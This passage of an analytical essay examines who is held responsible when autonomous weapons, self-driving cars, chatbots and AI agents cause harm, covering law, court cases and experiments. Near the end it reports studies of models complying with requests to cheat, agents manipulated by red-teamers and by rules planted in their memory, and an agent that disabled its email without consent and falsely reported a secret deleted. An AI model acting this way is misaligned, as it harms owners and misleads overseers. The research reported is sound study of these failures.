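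But the *Vincennes* had a human crew, and the other cases that Human Rights Watch cites on contractors involved a helicopter and a missile that hit friendly forces. These immunities protect armies and their suppliers whatever weapon they use, so banning autonomous weapons would not help people like the passengers' families. The immunities still make a gap in criminal liability more serious, because victims cannot sue instead.

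The difficulty of proving a defect has more to do with autonomy. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. But a weapon that kills civilians may be working as designed, since the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. A plaintiff would have to show that the death came from a malfunction or a bad design. A design claim would normally require comparing the weapon with a safer alternative, and few similar weapons may exist.

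A government could avoid these problems by compensating anyone its autonomous weapons harmed, without proof of fault or defect, as the United States does for people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this or that the weapons are useful enough to justify it. Its main objection is that compensation alone does not provide accountability, which also requires deterrence, moral blame and recognition that someone has wronged the victim. Armies already make voluntary payments to civilians' families while denying legal fault.

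Human Rights Watch therefore calls for a treaty and national laws banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argues that regulation would not be enough, because any permitted use could cause a death for which no one is held responsible. It makes a good case that existing law would let many people escape liability, but a weaker one that new law could not fix this. Human Rights Watch treats negligence mainly as a ground for civil claims and does not examine in detail a new crime of recklessly deploying a weapon.

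### Enforcing the law and changing it

Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be fairly easy to hold a state responsible for what its autonomous weapons did. A government cannot excuse an unlawful attack by its own forces by saying that a machine chose the target. No new rule is needed, but enforcement is a serious problem. Human Rights Watch cites a 2012 International Court of Justice ruling that states are immune from civil suits in other countries' courts, even over serious violations of international law. Making a state pay or change its conduct also does not punish any individual.

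In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If an autonomous weapon operates within that system, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does. This mostly requires armies to use powers they already have. They can record who approved a weapon, who set the limits of its mission and who received reports of faults, and they can discipline anyone who neglected their part. However, if everyone did their job properly, armies can use the chain of command to identify who should explain a killing, but there may be no one guilty of it to put on trial.

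The legal scholar Neha Jain, whose work Danaher discusses, suggests punishing reckless deployment so that more people could be prosecuted. Someone is reckless if she knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the officer wanted civilians to die or that the machine had committed a crime. If Human Rights Watch is right that direct responsibility requires intent, this would require new law, or at least a clear decision by the courts that recklessness is enough.

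An officer with good reason to trust a well-tested weapon would still go free. Human Rights Watch would count this as a failure of retribution, but criminal courts don't usually punish careful people for accidents with ordinary weapons either. The difficult cases are those in which the weapon does something that would be murder if a human soldier did it. A law against recklessness would let a court convict an officer of taking the risk, but not of murder.

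### What states have agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Their expert group's *Rolling Text* (December 2025) repeats this principle and extends it to responsibility. Under this text, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "in accordance with applicable international law" for their decisions about these weapons, and states should consider this throughout the weapon's life cycle.

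This wording stops an army from blaming the machine, but it does little about the problem Human Rights Watch described, that applicable international law makes so few individuals liable. An officer can remain fully responsible under the existing rules without having committed an offence under them.

Requirements about how the weapons work might matter more. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the draft had dropped a call for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. By August a draft again had such a requirement. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, commented on this requirement, on a ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and on specific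 measures for human judgement and control. A commander who could predict and understand her weapon would find it harder to plead ignorance, and traceable decisions would help investigators find out who had approved what.

Russia and the United States say existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons, while other states want new rules to close gaps in accountability, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the expert group's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and should not become the basis for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new law, welcomed the sentence about machines in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but insisted that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapons.

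The dispute came to a head at the convention's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), but all 128 parties had to agree. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, says that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish negotiations within a year.

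The majority made concessions through Friday night. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. The conference instead told states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, because both had been weakening the text for months. The talks will continue until 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, and any party can still block a binding result. National legislatures, or a treaty negotiated elsewhere, are therefore more likely to create a crime of reckless deployment in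 the next few years.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the Iranian town of Minab. KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, puts it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Humans selected the target, so no autonomous weapon was involved, but they used the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

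The best-supported cause of the strike is outdated intelligence. A preliminary inquiry, described by the New York Times and discussed in Lawfare, found that US officers created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite pictures showed the school's new walls and separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to doubt the target. Officials may also have ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform.

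The part that AI played is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. By September, Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Both accounts could be true if people supplied the bad data and skipped checks because the software was so fast. The pace of strikes was high. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

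So far hardly anyone has publicly answered for the strike, and no one is publicly known to have faced charges. The findings of an independent investigation reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, in April. An official told reporters that the later delay was due to a need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing until after the elections of 3 November. It had still published nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

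The strike almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions before an attack, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). That would make the United States responsible as a state. Convicting an individual would be harder, because the officers apparently meant to hit this building but believed it was a military target. If the accounts of ignored alerts are true, some superiors may have had the warning that command responsibility requires. But the doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake may not be one. Human Rights Watch's first obstacle can therefore arise even when every subordinate is human. A law against recklessness would suit this case better, since a court could ask who saw the alerts and why they went ahead.

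Sparrow foresaw the problem of people acting on a computer's judgement, but at Minab people seem to have made the crucial judgement themselves when they recorded the site as military years earlier. Someone then had to decide whether to check the site's status again, and the unpublished findings may show who that was.

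## Experiments and court cases: whom people blame and who has had to pay

When a machine kills someone, the relatives will probably want somebody punished, whatever philosophers and lawyers conclude about guilt. Danaher argued in 2016 that this wish would often go unsatisfied when a robot did the harm. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* summarises his reasoning. Humans are innate retributivists, who respond to harm by looking for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. Robots will do more harm as they spread and become more autonomous, but neither they nor their makers are likely to deserve punishment, so people will find no suitable culprit. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. He fears that people will then blame someone who took every precaution, that companies will steer the blame towards the robot, and that the public will lose trust in the law if courts keep refusing to punish anyone.

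Experiments can show whether people look for someone to blame and whom they choose, but not whether that person deserves the blame. For example, nine out of ten people could blame an engineer who had been careful.

### A war crime by a robot pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Each participant read one of two versions of a story, chosen at random. In both, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is Woods, an experienced human, in one version and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable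 of taking its own decisions", in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

Participants found the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but contrary to Sparrow's expectation, they did not find the idea of a responsible robot absurd. The robot's average moral responsibility score was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near it in Japan. Participants also held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot. The two differences roughly cancelled out, so the average responsibility score for the general and the pilot, human or robot, did not differ significantly between versions.

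This fits the first half of Danaher's prediction, since people assigned about as much responsibility when a machine flew the aircraft. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, so they did not measure the desire for retribution directly. They used a single story, always asked the questions in the same order, and tested only people in rich industrial democracies.

They also suggest that people partly excuse the general, because even with a robot pilot he scored lower than the human pilot. That interpretation seems strange, since the human pilot chose to bomb the soldiers and the general did not. Himmelreich could accept the general's higher score as correct, because the general took the risk of sending the robot. Sparrow would think it unfair to him. The ratings cannot settle this disagreement, although neither would defend blaming the robot.

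### Drivers who share control with a car

The driver of a partly automated car has to step in when the car makes a mistake, so both can fail at once. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) ran five studies on imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine, and participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the backup failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

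In the first study, with 786 Americans, the difference was about 17 points. Participants also blamed a machine less for the same mistake when a human shared control with it. A machine acting as main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would probably be too lenient with carmakers after such crashes, and that federal safety rules might be necessary.

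The effect was smaller in the more realistic studies, however. It was about 11 points out of 100 when 375 people read mock newspaper articles, and under 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The direction of the effect is well supported, but an effect this small is weak evidence for a prediction about juries, who also hear witnesses, lawyers and instructions from a judge. It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car, since they may be thinking of the company.

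Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because they compared a car that drives itself with a human who drives, not two drivers who share a car. People may blame a machine heavily when it is alone but shift some of the blame to a human when one is present.

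### The safety driver in Arizona

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator who barely controls an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the company behind it.

The Uber crash in Arizona is a good test of this idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the last seconds. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car, travelling at about 45 mph, was still more than 100 metres away. But the system never correctly identified her as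 a pedestrian or predicted her path, and Uber had designed it not to make emergency stops, in order to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", Fortune (2019) reported. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. She was looking down, and raised her eyes about a second before the impact.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

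Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced a criminal charge, which was negligent homicide. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county who reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, wrote that there was no basis for charging the company and gave no reasons. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should have put a second employee in the car and that a crash had only been a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

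Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, think it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay alert while a machine drives and then take over at once. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a criminal conviction declares someone a wrongdoer, so the state should be sure that person could have prevented the accident.

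These arguments excuse Vasquez only in part. A driver watching the road would have had several seconds to react. Investigators said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages and the show was playing on another phone. Either way, she had some control and probably deserved some blame. Elish's idea fits the case because Uber's managers had more control than she did over the brakes, the staffing and the training, and no criminal court examined what they had done. This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the NTSB easily found people who should have acted differently.

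### Benavides v. Tesla

Companies have differed in how much responsibility they accept for crashes. In 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a fatal crash that same year, Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility", according to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami disagreed with Tesla about the company's own responsibility.

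The case concerned a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and added punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, against Tesla alone:

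- Tesla's share of the losses: 0.33 × $129 million = about $42.6 million;
- punitive damages: $200 million;
- total for Tesla: about $242.6 million.

McGee's share came to about $86.4 million, but he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla owes nearly twice the victims' entire loss, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault, because most of that sum is punitive damages. The verdict is therefore closer to a judgement of culpability than an ordinary award of compensation is.

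Tesla may not have to pay all of it. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The limit would be about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation, and would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still undecided then.

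The jury blamed the driver more than the carmaker, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but it was not lenient with the carmaker. A single verdict cannot show how other juries will behave. A case in Texas may provide more evidence. A Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver says the car was on Autopilot. The woman's family has sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

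### Using a machine as an excuse

McGee trusted a machine too much, but other people may use one because it lets them profit from wrongdoing without explicitly asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. A participant who saw a two and reported a six gained four cents.

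In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, who could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those offered a machine used it. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
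| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants cheated most when they could tell the machine what they wanted without telling it how to get it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both humans and AI models. The study found no clear evidence that they asked the models to cheat more often than they asked the humans, but the models complied much more often. Across this study and a fourth, about underreporting taxable income, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax task.

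The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The stakes in the die game were also tiny, at most 60 cents, and Köbis and colleagues did not ask who was to blame for the cheating. Still, the dial is a poor excuse, because someone who sets it to maximise profit could have set it differently and has a fair idea of what will follow. She therefore seems to meet both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The training data is no better an excuse, because when Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the machine would do with each set of examples, the most common answers were correct.

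Air Canada tried a bolder version of this excuse. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

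The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company that replaces a clerk with a chatbot should not owe its customers less. The case was also easy to decide, because the airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy.

### Two new laws on liability

California has turned the tribunal's answer into a general rule. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with someone else.

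AB 316 therefore changes little for Matthias's elevator maker, which can still argue that no one could have predicted the failure. The law makes people answerable in a limited way, since they have to defend their own conduct and cannot blame the machine. It does not guarantee the victim any money or decide whether a careful maker deserves blame.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more to secure payment. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Victims can also ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity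 still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

A careful maker may therefore have to pay, which AB 316 does not require. But the maker can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. Makers of unpredictable learning systems will probably rely on it. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help Moffatt or the executive who missed his meeting. Human Rights Watch's objection to compensation without accountability also applies to the directive, because it mostly leaves culpability to criminal courts and ordinary negligence claims.

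### Agents with several people to answer to

An AI agent can take instructions from people who neither own it nor pay for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a shared chat server and extensive control over their own computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to them, often trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it. Like the agent that attacked Shambaugh, these agents could edit their own instructions.

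In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret it had received by email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its whole email setup without the owner's consent and reported that the secret was gone, though the message could still be recovered. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, the company that trained the model, or the agent itself. They leave the question open and conclude that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced.

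Part of the reason is that the agents tended to obey whoever spoke most urgently or most recently and could not reliably check who that was. The problem grew when agents interacted. An outsider planted a set of rules in one agent's memory, and that agent passed them on to another, so the second agent's owner could have been harmed by someone neither owner had ever dealt with.

The conclusion seems too strong for the email case. Several people could have prevented the damage, so it is more a problem of many hands than a responsibility gap. The study also cannot show how often such failures happen in normal use, because the researchers were trying to cause them and the agents resisted some attempts, such as a request to forge an email's sender. But after this study, an owner who gives an agent similar powers can hardly say that no one could have foreseen such damage.

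Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make the pessimistic case mathematically. They prove that, in their model, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions once the agents are sufficiently autonomous and humans and agents influence each other in a loop:

1. Anyone responsible must have contributed to the outcome.
2. No one's share may exceed what that party could have predicted.
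3. At least one party must bear a significant share.
4. The shares must add up to the whole.

The second and fourth conditions can conflict. In a simplified example, if four parties could each have predicted only a fifth of what happened, their shares add up to at most 4 × 20% = 80%, leaving at least 20% assigned to no one.

The fourth condition is easy to reject as a claim about morality. Kiener, for example, holds that several people can each be answerable for the whole harm, so their shares need not add up to any particular total. Juries do divide fault into shares that total 100%, as in *Benavides*, but they can compare the parties' conduct without measuring how much each could have predicted. Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for the full amount. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention this as a precedent for the shared accountability they think highly autonomous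 systems will need.

*Moffatt* suggests that an owner who lets an agent deal with the public should answer for what the agent tells them. It offers less guidance when a stranger persuades the agent to harm its own owner, who is then both the victim and the person who gave the agent its powers. A court could divide the fault among the owner, the stranger and the agent's developers, if someone can identify the stranger.
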